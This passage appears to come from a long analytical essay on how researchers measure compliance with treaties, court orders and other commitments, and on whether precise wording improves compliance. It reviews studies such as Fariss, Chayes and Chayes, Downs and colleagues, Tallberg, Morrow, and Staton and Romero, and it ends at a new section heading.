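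The State Department's reports on Guatemala show why scores from different years are hard to compare. The section on torture grew from 329 words in 1981 to 562 in 1991 and 3,669 in 2001. On one widely used scale, torture there was rated "frequent" in 1981, less severe in 1991 and "frequent" again in 2001. Torture may have become more common after 1991, but the change in rating may also reflect the longer section.

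Monitors also changed their categories. Guatemalan state agents often made opponents disappear in the 1960s and 1970s, but Amnesty did not document this until 1976 because its work did not at first cover disappearances. In 1999 the European Court of Human Rights said it might in future classify as torture some acts it had previously classified as "inhuman and degrading treatment".

To separate changes in conduct from changes in scrutiny, Fariss combined eight measures based on monitors' reports with five datasets of extreme events such as genocides and political executions. Researchers update the event data when new evidence appears, but nobody revises old annual reports. In simplified form, his model gives the probability that a country receives the worst score on a measure as F(α − βθ), where θ is the country's true respect for human rights, β is how closely the measure tracks it, and α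 is a cut-off that rises as monitors become stricter. F is an S-shaped curve that converts α − βθ into a probability.

A rising standard can hide an improvement in respect. Suppose, for illustration, that β is 1 and that respect (θ) and the standard (α) are both 0. The probability of the worst score is then 50%. If respect rises to 1 and the standard stays the same, the probability falls to 27%. If the standard also rises to 1, the probability stays at 50% and the improvement does not appear in the data.

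Fariss compared a version of the model in which every cut-off stayed fixed with one in which the cut-offs for the report-based measures could change over time. When he allowed the standard to change, estimated respect for human rights improved over time. Earlier studies had puzzled researchers by finding that countries that ratified the UN Convention Against Torture were more likely to commit abuses than those that did not. With the corrected data, ratification is associated with greater respect for human rights, though selection could explain the association. Fariss developed this result in *The Changing Standard of Accountability and the Positive Relationship between Human Rights* (2017).

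Cingranelli and Filippov disputed the claim that standards had changed and human rights had improved. Cingranelli had helped create one of the report-based scales. Fariss replied that the two had provided little evidence for their position and that their critique contained many factual errors.

The model's estimates depend heavily on the assumption that all thirteen measures reflect a single underlying trait. If governments stopped committing massacres but kept beating prisoners, the event data would improve while the report-based scores stayed flat, and this could wrongly appear in the model as stricter monitoring. Governments do sometimes switch methods. Fariss himself cites the Philippines, where the authorities began making opponents disappear to avoid scrutiny of other abuses. The longer reports and the court's ruling are good evidence that standards rose, but the size of the improvement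 in human rights is much less certain.

This problem especially affects vague terms, because monitors can read "degrading treatment" more strictly without anyone amending the treaty. A limit of 60 litres per mile leaves less room for reinterpretation, although patrols can still look harder for violations. In the earlier example, compliance with vague promises appeared to be 90% when researchers detected 20% of the breaches. If closer scrutiny raised the detection rate to 60%, apparent compliance would fall to 70%, just below the 73% for precise promises, even though nobody's conduct had changed.

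### What a study would need to record

Researchers have to list the promises, and the occasions when each came due, before they look at the outcomes. For a promise to test every model before release, they can count the releases. A promise to "act responsibly" applies all the time, so there is nothing obvious to count. Simmons describes the same difficulty with treaties, where the right denominator for a compliance rate is unclear. Compliance rates for court rulings are more convincing, but she warns that the rulings are probably a biased sample, because governments unwilling to make concessions are unlikely to go to court.

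For each occasion, the researcher should record whether the evidence shows that the party kept the promise, shows that it didn't, or leaves the matter open. It also helps to note why a case remains open, since more disclosure could resolve it if the facts are hidden, but only an agreed interpretation will help if the facts are known and the text is unclear. Some data on the laws of war already include a separate rating of how clearly an act was illegal.

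The researcher also needs a measure of scrutiny, such as the number of inspections or the length of the monitors' reports. To compare cases over time, the researcher needs a fixed standard, which may mean rescoring old cases under the current one. That is possible only if enough evidence about the old cases survives.

An audit of a random sample can then replace the presumption about unresolved cases. In the worked example, 80 of the 100 vague promises left no evidence either way. Suppose auditors with access to the parties' files examine a random 20 of these and find that 10 were kept. The best estimate is then that 40 of the 80 were kept. Adding the 10 proven cases gives the true rate of 50%. A sample of 20 leaves a wide margin of error, but the estimate no longer depends on the researcher's presumption.

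Access to files will not resolve borderline cases. Simmons notes that some researchers judge ambiguous conduct by what the parties generally expected. A study could also give several people the same facts and text and ask each separately whether the party kept its promise. If they often disagree about the vague promises, the study should report a range of compliance rates for those promises instead of a single rate.

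## Why treaty obligations are broken

How much precise wording helps depends on why parties break their commitments. Treaty specialists offer two main explanations. On the managerial account, most breaches are unintentional, and the other parties can help to correct them. On the enforcement account, governments break treaties when they benefit from doing so and stop when others impose penalties that outweigh the benefit.

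### The managerial account

Chayes and Chayes (1993) argued in *On Compliance* that governments rarely set out to break a treaty. They assumed that states tend to comply, though they admitted that nobody could verify this. It is unclear, for example, how to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They thought the assumption reasonable because officials save effort by following an established rule instead of reassessing its advantages and drawbacks every year. Governments also don't have to sign treaties that go against their interests, and they generally accept that they are obliged to obey the ones they sign.

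If governments mean to comply, most breaches must have a cause other than intent. Chayes and Chayes proposed three: ambiguous wording, lack of capacity and the time that large changes take.

Ambiguous terms leave room for honest disagreement, but they also let a party test what the other side will tolerate. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union required each side to put its early-warning radars "along the periphery" of its territory, facing outward. The Soviet Union built some radars as far as 400 kilometres from the border, where it was debatable whether they were still on the periphery, and the United States did not react. Some observers thought this encouraged the Soviet Union to build its next radar at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border and pointing across Siberia.

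Capacity matters most when a government promises to change what other people do. Any government can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. But if it promises to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 30%, it has to pass laws, write regulations and make power companies and drivers obey them. Even reporting can exceed a government's capacity. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer required each member to report its annual consumption of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Four years after the signing, only about half the members had fully met this requirement. Most of the others were developing countries, and a group of experts concluded that these countries could not produce the figures without technical help.

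A country can also still be moving toward compliance. Many treaties allow for this with transitional periods, or by starting with light duties and adding heavier ones later. Where a treaty does neither, a willing but slow government will look like a violator if its compliance is assessed in the early years.

The remedies follow from the causes. Better procedures for settling disputes can clarify an ambiguous text, while money and technical help can make up for a lack of capacity. Transparency should bring national policies into line over time, because a government whose conduct is visible has to explain it. The other parties can then examine its excuses one by one, until it must either comply or openly defy the rule. After years of such scrutiny over its Krasnoyarsk radar, the Soviet Union admitted that the radar breached the treaty and agreed to dismantle it.

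On this account, clearer wording prevents breaches caused by misreading, but not those caused by lack of capacity or slow change. It can also create new breaches. The Vienna Convention, which preceded the Montreal Protocol, asked its members to cooperate "in accordance with the means at their disposal and their capabilities". A poor country could hardly breach that, whereas the Protocol's exact reporting duty put about half the members in breach. The duty was still useful, because the missing reports showed which countries needed help.

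The evidence that deliberate breaches are rare is fairly thin. Chayes and Chayes appeal to "a passing familiarity with foreign affairs" and cite a survey of two centuries of American foreign policy by the political scientist Robert Keohane. He identified only forty "theoretically interesting" cases in which a commitment had become inconvenient and compliance was seriously in question. Some of Chayes and Chayes's success stories involved threats. Japan joined a moratorium on whaling after the United States threatened trade sanctions, and accepted a ban on ivory imports after the United States hinted at them.

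### The enforcement account

Downs and colleagues argued that compliance is high mainly because most treaties demand little. They also used a model of two countries that tax each other's exports to explain why treaties that demand more should need more punishment.

Each of the two governments wants some protection for its industries, whatever the other country does, and each suffers from the other's tariff. Without a treaty, both charge tariffs of 100%. The treaty requires both to cut their tariffs by the same amount. A government that cheats keeps its industries protected while its exporters enjoy the other country's lower tariff. The other country then stops complying, and both go back to high tariffs for a set number of periods.

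A government that cares only about its own pay-off will keep the treaty if cheating once would gain it no more than it would lose during the punishment. If both sides return to their original tariffs for *n* periods after the breach, this condition is:

G ≤ B × (δ + δ² + … + δⁿ)

G is the one-off gain from cheating, and B is a government's benefit from the treaty in each period. The discount factor, δ, is the value of a benefit in the next period relative to the same benefit now. Downs and colleagues set it at 0.95, which corresponds to an interest rate of about 5%. At that value, the sum in brackets is 0.95 for one period of punishment, 1.85 for two and 19 for a punishment that never ends.

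In their example, a 5% tariff cut needs two periods of punishment to deter cheating. Even permanent punishment can't sustain a cut of more than 37.19%, which would leave tariffs at about 63%. Because one period of punishment is too little for the 5% cut and two are enough, the condition above implies that cheating gains a government between 0.95 and 1.85 times the treaty's benefit per period. At the 37% limit, cheating gains it 19 times that treaty's benefit per period. A cut about seven times as deep therefore makes the gain from cheating, relative to the treaty's benefit, at least ten times as large.

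The temptation to cheat grows this fast because a government loses little by moving slightly away from the tariff it prefers, but loses more with each further step. Downs and colleagues approximate in an appendix that doubling a small tariff cut quadruples the gain from cheating but only about doubles the benefit of the treaty.

The 37% limit depends on the pay-offs that Downs and colleagues chose for their example, so it isn't an estimate for any real trade agreement. They conclude more generally that deeper treaties need heavier punishment whenever governments have something to gain by cheating. The punishment could come from a court, from retaliation by another country or from the loss of cooperation on some other matter. The violator's loss has to be at least as large as its gain from cheating, which may be more or less than the harm it did to others.

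In the model, each country can always tell when the other has cheated. In practice it may not, and precise wording could help. If a country recognises only a fraction *q* of the other's breaches, the right-hand side of the condition must be multiplied by *q*. If the punishment is permanent and countries recognise half of all breaches, the treaty survives only if the gain from cheating is less than 9.5 times the treaty's benefit per period. If exact wording raises the share to 90%, the limit rises to 17.1, so the countries can sustain a deeper treaty. But if nobody punishes breaches, the right-hand side is zero whatever the value of *q*, so precision does nothing to deter cheating.

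### Disputed cases

Downs and colleagues looked for treaties that governments had broken on purpose. They accept that the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s caused some of the trouble over Japanese bases in the Pacific by leaving terms such as "naval base" and "fortification" undefined. But the treaty also set exact limits on ships. It allowed the parties to convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, and two American carriers, the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga*, weighed closer to 36,000. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20% larger than Japan had announced. Confusion or lack of capacity can hardly explain these discrepancies. The United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics discouraged it from responding to the ones it knew about.

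Fishing rules show a similar pattern. The European Union's ban on drift nets longer than 2.5 kilometres was clear, yet fishermen in the Mediterranean widely ignored it. In international fisheries more generally, Downs and colleagues accept that monitoring catches is expensive, but point out that the developed countries responsible for many of the violations could have afforded it.

Both sides cite the success of the equipment rule for oil tankers as evidence for their view. Chayes and Chayes credit easy monitoring, while Downs and colleagues stress the threat of detention in port, which cost an operator about $20,000 a day. Because the rule combined easy monitoring with the threat of detention, its success can't show which mattered more.

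A ruling by an international court or panel settles what the text requires, so it comes closer to isolating the effect of clarity. In a dispute over hormone-treated beef, the European Union accepted that World Trade Organization (WTO) decisions against its import ban were valid, but kept the ban. *Paths to Compliance* (Tallberg 2002) reports that the losing governments had refused to comply with four of the WTO's 32 final decisions by April 2000. The other 28 don't prove that clarification works on its own, since the WTO could authorise the winning side to retaliate.

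These cases show that some breaches are deliberate, but they can't establish how common such breaches are, because each side picked examples to make its point.

### Tests on European Union law

Evidence from the European Union is more extensive and less selective. The European Commission, the EU's executive, looks for member states that break EU law and can take them to the European Court of Justice. Member states are generally subject to the same rules, so differences in wording are unlikely to explain why some break them more often than others.

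Tallberg reports that the Commission opened 15,577 cases against twelve member states between 1978 and 2000 by sending a formal notice. It sent a more detailed legal opinion in 5,900 of them (38%) and referred 1,737 (11%) to the Court. Informal talks had already cleared up many misunderstandings before the formal notice. Of the 1,900 cases the Commission closed in 1999, 40% never reached the formal notice.

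He attributes the falling numbers to a mixture of help and pressure. The EU gives poorer regions money to adapt and issues guidance on unclear rules, but the Commission also publicises violations and threatens to go to court. The totals don't show how much each influence contributed, since a government might settle because it feared a judgment or because it had finally passed a delayed law.

Governments' behavior after a Court ruling is more informative, because by then they knew what the law required. Before 1993, the only remedy for an ignored judgment was another court case, and the number of ignored judgments kept growing. The Court then gained the power to impose daily fines. From 1997 to 2000, the Commission proposed fines of €6,000 to €264,000 a day in 21 cases. The Court had to impose a fine in only one of them, against Greece for waste dumping in Crete. One of the cases settled under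 the new system concerned an 11-year-old judgment against France. This is good evidence that a credible penalty can bring about compliance when a clear ruling has not, although it comes from a small group of cases in which governments were unusually stubborn.

Tallberg also found examples of both causes of breach. The EU modelled its air pollution directives on German practice, so Germany had little to change. Spain would have had to make expensive improvements, and its authorities refused to carry the directives out. Finland, by contrast, was slow to adopt EU law because the Åland Islands, a partly self-governing region, had their own legislative powers. After Finland found a way to deal with this, the number of cases against it fell from 290 in 1996 to 44 in 1999.

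Börzel, Hofmann and colleagues (2010), in *Obstinate and Inefficient*, used more than 6,300 violations of EU law to compare the two accounts statistically. They also tested a third explanation, based on how legitimate people consider the law. Powerful states were the most likely to break EU law, which fits the enforcement account if powerful states can better resist pressure. Small countries with efficient bureaucracies complied best. Capacity also made a difference among powerful states, as the United Kingdom complied much better than Italy, which had similar political power but a far less efficient bureaucracy. In an earlier version, *Recalcitrance, Inefficiency, and Support for European Integration*, Borzel, Dudziak and colleagues (2007) reported that a model combining enforcement and management explained more than the alternatives.

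*Law and Order in the European Union*, an analysis of violations from 1978 to 2002, concludes that neither of the two accounts can explain the differences between countries unless researchers also consider how independent each government is of its parliament. Part of this disagreement is about labels, since Tallberg counts slow parliamentary procedures, such as Italy's, as a lack of capacity. The countries that joined the EU in 2004 are harder to explain. Sedelmeier (2009) finds their record puzzling because they had no part in writing the rules and had limited administrative capacity, so both accounts would lead one to expect serious problems.

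All these comparisons depend on the breaches that the Commission found and chose to pursue. Börzel (2001) warned that no data measure the actual level of non-compliance in the EU. The figures also provide little information about the most contentious obligations. In *Why Noncompliance?*, a review of a later book by Börzel, Finke observes that non-compliance with market rules is only a limited problem in the EU, but that most members did not comply with its scheme for resettling migrants. This roughly fits what the enforcement account predicts for obligations that governments strongly dislike.

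Assistance and the threat of penalties can also depend on each other. Tallberg reports that under the ozone treaties, discussion and assistance resolved most failures to comply, but Russia persistently neglected its commitments until associated institutions threatened penalties. A threat alone would have done little for the developing countries that did not know how to compile their CFC figures.

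### Explaining one missed target

Suppose a country promised to cut its sulphur dioxide emissions by 30% by the end of 2030, from 1 million tonnes a year to 700,000. When the deadline arrives, it still emits 900,000 tonnes. The target is exact and nobody disputes the figures, so the government can't have misunderstood what it had promised. It may have been unable to meet the target or decided not to.

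Tallberg's test is whether the central government could have secured compliance on its own. If regional governments control the power stations and refuse to fit filters, the central government lacks capacity. If the environment minister could have ordered the filters but gave in to the electricity companies, the breach was a choice, even if the minister says there was no alternative. An investigator could look for other evidence too:

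| Evidence | Suggests the government couldn't comply | Suggests it chose not to |
|---|---|---|
| Preparations | It asked for engineers and money well before 2030 | It cut the inspectors' budget after signing |
| Similar tasks | It also fails to collect taxes from the power stations | It collects those taxes without difficulty |
| Exceptions | Even companies with no political influence ignore the rules | It exempted the companies with the best connections |
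| Reporting | It announced the shortfall early | It hid the figures until outsiders measured the emissions |

None of these facts is conclusive alone. A government that tried to comply and failed might hide the failure out of embarrassment. The investigator should also check whether emissions are still falling. If the power stations have ordered their filters and will fit them by 2032, the main problem may be that the deadline was too early.

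A country's acceptance of free filters is weak evidence that it couldn't afford them, because a country that could afford them might also accept them and spend the money on something else. Training is a better test because it helps only if the staff didn't already know how to run the filters they own. If emissions fall after engineers train the staff, lack of skill was probably the obstacle.

Threatening a penalty can also help distinguish unwillingness from inability. If emissions drop within weeks of the threat, without new equipment or staff, the government could presumably have complied all along. A slow response is harder to interpret, because pressure may push a willing but disorganised government to build the capacity it lacks.

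Sometimes both explanations are true. The government may have too few inspectors because it chose for years not to hire them, so that by 2030 it couldn't have met the target even if it had changed its mind. Money for inspectors would then help only if the government agreed to hire them, and a fine would achieve little until it did.

The other parties can't tell from the exact target which explanation of the breach is right, but without it they might never have agreed that there was a breach.

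## What treaty studies find about precise wording

Researchers have to measure precision before they can test whether states keep precise obligations better than vague ones. Their methods can produce very different ratings for the same text, and each leaves out something that affects how precise an obligation is.

### Measuring precision

Length is the easiest thing to measure, but it is a weak guide to how precisely a treaty is worded. Among the founding treaties of 76 international organisations, the correlation between the number of sentences and the share of sentences that contain vague words is only about 0.2. A longer treaty might leave less open, but it can also be long because it sets up committees and budgets or hedges every duty with exceptions.

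The DIMI index, short for "dictionary-based measure of imprecision", is based on the share of a treaty's sentences that are imprecise. Its dictionary began with seven words that scholars often treat as signs of vagueness: "appropriate", "reasonable", "critical", "necessary", "essential", "substantial" and "adequate". With their synonyms, it has 54 words. A computer splits each treaty into sentences and counts a sentence as imprecise if it contains at least one of these words. A treaty with 200 sentences, 20 of them imprecise, would score 0.10, close to the average of 0.093 for the 76 founding treaties.

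This method takes little effort and anyone can repeat it, but it misses what a text leaves out. The Bangkok Declaration of 1967, which founded the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, scores zero. It is very short and says little about how its members would make decisions. The Helsinki Final Act, which negotiators argued over word by word for more than two years, has the highest score, at 0.23.

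Two orders from the Inter-American Court of Human Rights show how a word list can get precision backwards. In *Rational Remedies*, Staton and Romero (2019) give as a standard example of vagueness an order that told Brazil only to investigate "the facts that gave rise to the violations". They contrast it with an order that told Venezuela to protect witnesses, remove legal obstacles, give the victims' families access to every stage of the investigation and publish the outcome. Because the order to Venezuela also contains the words "reasonable", "adequate" and "necessary", a computer using the word list would rate it as imprecise and the order to Brazil as precise.

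A human reader would notice that the order to Brazil leaves out almost everything. Koremenos and Hong's *Explaining Away the Human Rights Dummy* had human coders rate 234 international agreements on a four-point scale from very vague to very precise. The drawback is that readers disagree. For instance, Abbott and colleagues described the European Union as highly precise, while other scholars have called it deliberately imprecise.

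Raters who know how a dispute turned out may also let that influence their ratings. The first person to rate the Inter-American Court's orders had also read the reports on compliance, so Staton and Romero had a second person rate the orders without seeing those reports. The two agreed fairly well, scoring 0.69 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Any single precision score for a whole treaty hides differences between its provisions. A treaty might set an exact deadline for reporting emissions but only a vague duty to reduce them, and a government could meet the deadline while ignoring the duty. It makes more sense to rate each provision separately, as Mulesky and colleagues did for human rights treaties, and then check compliance with that provision.

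### Why some agreements are more precise

The precision of agreements varies a lot by subject. Koremenos and Hong report that 98% of the economic agreements in their sample were somewhat or very precise, compared with 81% of security agreements, 70% of environmental agreements and 61% of human rights agreements. A simple comparison of precise and vague agreements would therefore partly compare economic agreements with human rights agreements, and governments have quite different reasons to comply with each.

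Koremenos and Hong think the difference comes from the problems governments are trying to solve. Some agreements are worth having only if governments match each other's conduct exactly. If two rival powers merely promised to "reduce ballistic weapons", the one that cut more could end up worse off than with no treaty. In a child labour agreement, by contrast, one country might define a child as anyone under 18 and another as anyone under 15, but both would still prefer this loose agreement to none.

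Human rights negotiators often disagree about which standard to adopt but seldom need everyone to follow exactly the same one. Coders found serious disagreement over the standard among the negotiators of 56% of the human rights agreements, compared with 27% of the whole sample. They found a strong need for identical conduct in only 5%, compared with 26% overall. After Koremenos and Hong controlled for these differences and for the number of parties, human rights agreements no longer stood out as imprecise.

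Rivals who would suffer badly from a mismatch have good reason to write exact limits, watch each other closely and respond to cheating. If they keep those limits very well, the reason may be the high stakes and close surveillance rather than the exact wording.

The sample may also leave out some of the vaguest promises. In *What's Left Out and Why?*, Koremenos (2012) explains that the sample came from agreements governments had registered with the United Nations, so it does not cover unregistered informal understandings. She also excluded agreements too vague for anyone to judge performance, although this removed few if any.

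### Courts in place of exact wording

Koremenos and Hong report a statistically significant finding that precise agreements are less likely to give an international body the authority to settle disputes. Koremenos suggests one reason is that extremely precise wording may leave no disagreements about its meaning. Giving a court this authority could also be a substitute for precise wording. Governments that can't agree on the details may accept a loose text and let a court work them out, much as European courts did with the early competition rules.

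The DIMI index similarly shows that the founding treaties of international organisations contain more vague sentences when governments delegate more decisions to the organisation's staff and other bodies. This is only a correlation, and it covers many kinds of delegation besides dispute settlement.

If drafters use courts and exact wording as substitutes, a comparison that ignores courts can make precision look less useful than it is. Suppose exact wording raises compliance by 10 percentage points and a court raises it by another 10. If 20% of precise treaties and 60% of vague ones have a court, compliance will be only 6 points higher for the precise treaties. But courts may also expose breaches, which would make the vague treaties look worse than they are because more of them have courts. A researcher would need to compare treaties with similar courts to avoid both errors.

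Vague agreements can still include penalties. Koremenos found provisions for punishing violators in 44% of the human rights agreements, compared with 46% of the economic, 17% of the security, and 9% of the environmental agreements. Only six of the 234 agreements provided help with compliance, which is surprisingly few if, as Chayes and Chayes argued, most breaches come from ambiguity and lack of capacity.

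A treaty's formal provisions may not show what governments expect to happen. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has no formal provisions for punishment, although cheating could be tempting and extremely dangerous. Koremenos argues that in such cases governments may deliberately leave punishment out of the text while understanding that it remains possible. If so, a researcher who relied on the text would wrongly record that violators faced no threat of punishment.

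### Clear and disputed breaches in the laws of war

*When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (Morrow, 2007) examines how warring states treated each other. Morrow describes the data more fully in draft book chapters for IILJ's *Hauser Globalization Colloquium Fall 2009* (2009), a New York University seminar series. The data cover wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. Each case is one country's treatment of one enemy on one issue, such as French treatment of German prisoners in the First World War.

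For each case, researchers rated how serious and frequent the violations were, what part the government played in them, and how clearly they broke the law. They combined seriousness and frequency into four levels of compliance. Of the 947 cases with evidence, 41% showed full compliance, 32% high compliance, 21% low compliance and 6% noncompliance. For chemical weapons, the researchers presumed full compliance whenever specialist sources reported no use.

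Morrow measures the clarity of the breach rather than the clarity of the treaty's wording. The distinction matters because the same text can be breached clearly in one case and arguably in another. An 1899 declaration prohibited projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. When Germany attacked with chlorine at Ypres in April 1915, it released the gas from cylinders and claimed that this was lawful. Germany later used gas shells, which were a clear breach. It could defend the first attack because the declaration specified the method of delivery so exactly. A ban on "poison gas" would have been less specific about the method but would have left Germany without that excuse.

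Whether a breach is clear should matter in war because no court can step in while the fighting continues. Each side has to enforce the rules by responding in kind, which Morrow calls reciprocity. But a government may not know whether its enemy broke a rule deliberately, made a mistake or interpreted the rule differently. Clear breaches should be easier to recognise and respond to, and the prospect of a response could deter them.

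Morrow found that the effect of clarity on reciprocity depended on ratification, the formal step by which a state accepts a treaty as binding. Where at least one side hadn't ratified the relevant treaty, reciprocity was stronger when breaches were clear. The difference was significant beyond the 0.001 level in Morrow's 2007 article, a result Koremenos and Hong quote. Where both sides had ratified, clarity had no discernible effect, and the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction.

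Simple averages from the IILJ chapters show much the same pattern. In the table below, each side of a warring pair has a score from 1 (full compliance) to 4 (noncompliance). The gap is the difference between the two scores, so a smaller gap means the sides behaved more alike. The total is the sum of the two scores, so a higher total means worse conduct.

| Clearest breach by either side | Neither had ratified: pairs | Gap | Total | Both had ratified: pairs | Gap | Total |
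|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legally disputed | 27 | 0.78 | 3.52 | 5 | 0.60 | 3.40 |
| Probable breach | 34 | 0.76 | 4.06 | 28 | 0.57 | 3.71 |
| Definite breach | 60 | 0.60 | 4.97 | 164 | 0.68 | 4.49 |

As breaches become clearer, the gap between enemies' conduct in Morrow's results falls from 0.78 to 0.60 where neither side had ratified, but rises from 0.60 to 0.68 where both had. A small gap doesn't mean good conduct, since two armies that both kill all their prisoners have a gap of zero. The results therefore don't establish that clearer law made either side behave better.

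The lack of an effect where both sides had ratified is also weak evidence that clarity makes no difference there, because only five of those pairs had legally disputed breaches. One possible explanation is that ratification had already settled most arguments about what the rules meant. The draft is less careful in its conclusions, which present it as a general finding that warring parties respond more strongly to clear breaches.

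### Why disputed breaches seem less harmful

In the table's totals, conduct was worse where breaches were clearer, whether or not the two sides had ratified. At first glance, this could suggest that clear rules encourage atrocities.

Morrow has a more convincing explanation. Very bad conduct, such as executing hundreds of prisoners, usually breaks the law beyond any doubt, while disputed breaches are less likely to be serious or frequent. The severity of the conduct therefore affects both the compliance score and the clarity rating, so the two would be related even if the law's wording influenced no one.

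This also complicates the comparison between ratified and unratified treaties. Among pairs with at least one violation, the breaches were clear in 164 of 195 cases (84%) where both sides had ratified, but in only 60 of 121 (50%) where neither had. The ratified pairs in the table above add up to 197, not 195, but the difference is too small to matter. The average totals for the two groups are almost identical, at 4.36 with ratification and 4.39 without.

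Ratified pairs nevertheless score better at every level of clarity. If they had the same mix of disputed, probable and definite breaches as the unratified pairs, their average total would be about 4.03 instead of 4.36. Ratification therefore appears to have improved conduct, but the ratified pairs' large share of clear breaches appears to have hidden this in the average.

That adjustment could be misleading, though. Ratification may turn an otherwise disputable breach into a definite one. Some fairly mild violations would then move into the "definite" group for ratified pairs, improving that group's average even if no soldier behaved differently. The disputed group would improve too, because it would lose its more serious cases. The better scores at each level might therefore reflect how researchers classified the breaches.

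The subject of a rule mattered much more than its clarity. Compliance was best for chemical weapons and worst for the treatment of civilians, about one level apart on the four-level scale. Morrow attributes this largely to who can break each rule. Soldiers can't use chemical weapons unless their commanders supply them, but any armed soldier can kill or rob a civilian. A government may therefore sincerely accept an exact rule on civilians and still fail to make its army follow it.

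### Standards that do not legally bind

Commitments that create little or no legal obligation are often called soft law. Koremenos notes that lawyers often take imprecise or very general wording as a sign that governments did not mean to bind themselves. Soft law therefore tends to be both vague and non-binding. If states break it more often, researchers can't easily tell whether the vague wording or the lack of legal force is responsible. To separate the two, they would need to compare precise non-binding commitments with equally precise binding ones.

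Aerial bombing offers some evidence about wartime conduct without legal obligation, because no treaty on it came into force during the period Morrow studied. His team judged bombing partly by a draft convention of 1938 that nobody signed. Compliance with these standards ranked fourth among the eight issues compared, ahead of compliance with the prisoner-of-war treaties.

Some of the sides with good records under the draft convention had hardly any aircraft with which to bomb their enemies' cities, so the records don't show that it worked as well as a treaty. North Korea, for example, counts as compliant in the Korean War. Most of the large bombing campaigns were by democracies, including the United States in every war it fought from the Second World War onward.

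Democracies had the worst record on issues where they hadn't ratified a treaty, and a much better one where they had. Bombing accounts for about a third of the extra violations by democracies on issues where they hadn't ratified. For other governments, ratification alone made little difference. Legal obligation may restrain democracies, but Morrow also describes ratification as a signal that a democracy intends to comply. The pattern could therefore arise because democracies that already intended to comply were more likely to ratify. Similar selection might explain the findings on the IMF's Article VIII.

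Across all the issues, full compliance was only slightly more common when both sides had ratified (42%) than when they hadn't (39%). Morrow's statistical model, which allows for the issue, the intensity of the war and other differences, indicates that ratification by both sides strengthened reciprocity and made full compliance somewhat more likely.

### Clear and vague orders from one court

Court orders allow a closer comparison than treaties do, because the same judges can issue clear and vague orders to the same government in the same case. Staton and Romero studied 292 orders in 45 cases that the Inter-American Court of Human Rights decided between 2005 and 2009. The orders told governments how to make amends for violations that the Court had found.

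Staton and Romero classed the Court's orders as clear, somewhat clear or vague, and one case about deaths in a Venezuelan prison included all three. The clear order required the government to pay $75,000 for each of 37 executed victims. The somewhat clear order required a public apology within six months, but did not say exactly where or how. The vague order required a human rights training programme for police and prison officials, but left most of the details open. Staton and Romero combined the first two groups for their main analysis because they found no difference between them in practice.

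Governments carried out 81 of 204 clear orders (40%) and 12 of 85 vague ones (14%), so they obeyed clear orders almost three times as often. They delayed or resisted 74% of the clear orders and 96% of the vague ones.

The Court's staff followed up each order by collecting information from the government, the victims' representatives and others, so a breach was less likely to go unnoticed than under most treaties. But an order counted as carried out only when the Court was satisfied, and that is harder to prove when the order is vague. Some governments may have made real efforts to train their police and got no credit for them.

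The bigger difficulty is that clear orders tend to be easier to obey. Haglund and Parente, in *The Price of Justice*, report that states pay court-ordered damages more often than they carry out the same court's other orders, although some states take much longer to pay than others. An exact sum removes doubt about what the government must do, but paying it also takes much less work than reforming a prison service.

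Differences in the orders' difficulty could produce a gap like the one in the Court's record even if wording had no effect. Suppose that governments carry out 50% of easy orders and 15% of hard ones, however clearly the Court writes them. If 140 of 200 clear orders are easy and all the vague orders are hard, governments will carry out 79 of the clear orders, or about 40%, and 15% of the vague ones.

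Staton and Romero tried to separate difficulty from wording by asking whether a reasonable person could complete each task without expertise in making policy. They classed payments, apologies and the publication of judgments as simple, and criminal investigations, changes in the law and new programmes as difficult. When they added this measure to their model of compliance, the estimated effect of clear wording shrank. The predicted rate of compliance in a typical case was 78% for simple tasks and 37% for difficult ones.

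The division into simple and difficult tasks is rough. Changing a constitution and setting up a short training course both count as difficult, so the division may not remove the whole problem. Comparing precise and vague orders of the same type would be more convincing. Orders to investigate crimes would suit this well, because coders rated about half of them as vague.

The judges also chose their wording for reasons that could skew the results. In the theory Staton and Romero tested, judges write vaguely when they know what outcome they want but not how to achieve it, so that local officials can use their own knowledge. Vague wording can also protect a court from embarrassment by making it harder for outsiders to prove that a government defied an order. If judges wrote vaguely when they expected defiance, vague orders would have a poor compliance record even if the wording made no difference.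 But the theory also predicts clearer orders for governments that disagree strongly with the court, which would make clear wording look less effective than it was. Staton and Romero found no evidence that a country's human rights record affected how clearly the Court wrote.

The statistical support is also weaker for full compliance than for delay and resistance. After a correction for eight comparisons, the link between clear wording and compliance had a p-value of 0.072, just above the usual 0.05 cutoff, while the link with less resistance had a p-value below 0.001. Neither figure accounts for how difficult the task was. Clear wording probably helps, since it gives a reluctant government fewer excuses for delay, but the effect is likely to be well below the 26-point gap between the raw compliance rates.

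Even a real increase in compliance might not improve the result the Court wanted. If the judges ordered a ten-hour course for every prison officer, they could easily check attendance. But local officials might know that understaffing caused the abuse and that a course would do nothing to stop it. A vaguer order to prevent abuse would be harder to enforce but would let willing officials hire more guards.

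Staton and Romero write that the ideal test would assign clear and vague wording to orders at random. None of the researchers in the table below could do that, and only some of their results concern compliance.

| Study | Comparison | Result | Could wording be the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morrow, with the IILJ chapters | Clear and disputed breaches where at least one side had not ratified | Enemies matched each other's conduct more closely when breaches were clear | Possibly, but the measure is the clarity of the breach, and closer matching can mean worse conduct |
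| Morrow, with the IILJ chapters | Clear and disputed breaches where both sides had ratified | No discernible effect of clarity | Unclear, because very few breaches were disputed |
| Staton and Romero | Clear and vague orders from one court | Governments carried out 40% of clear orders and 14% of vague ones | Probably in part, but clear orders were also easier |
| Haglund and Parente | Damages and other orders from the same court | Governments paid damages at higher rates | Cannot tell, because payments are both clearer and easier |
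| Koremenos and Hong | Precise and vague agreements | Precise agreements were less likely to delegate the settling of disputes | Not a test of compliance |

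## Detailed rules, broad standards and loopholes

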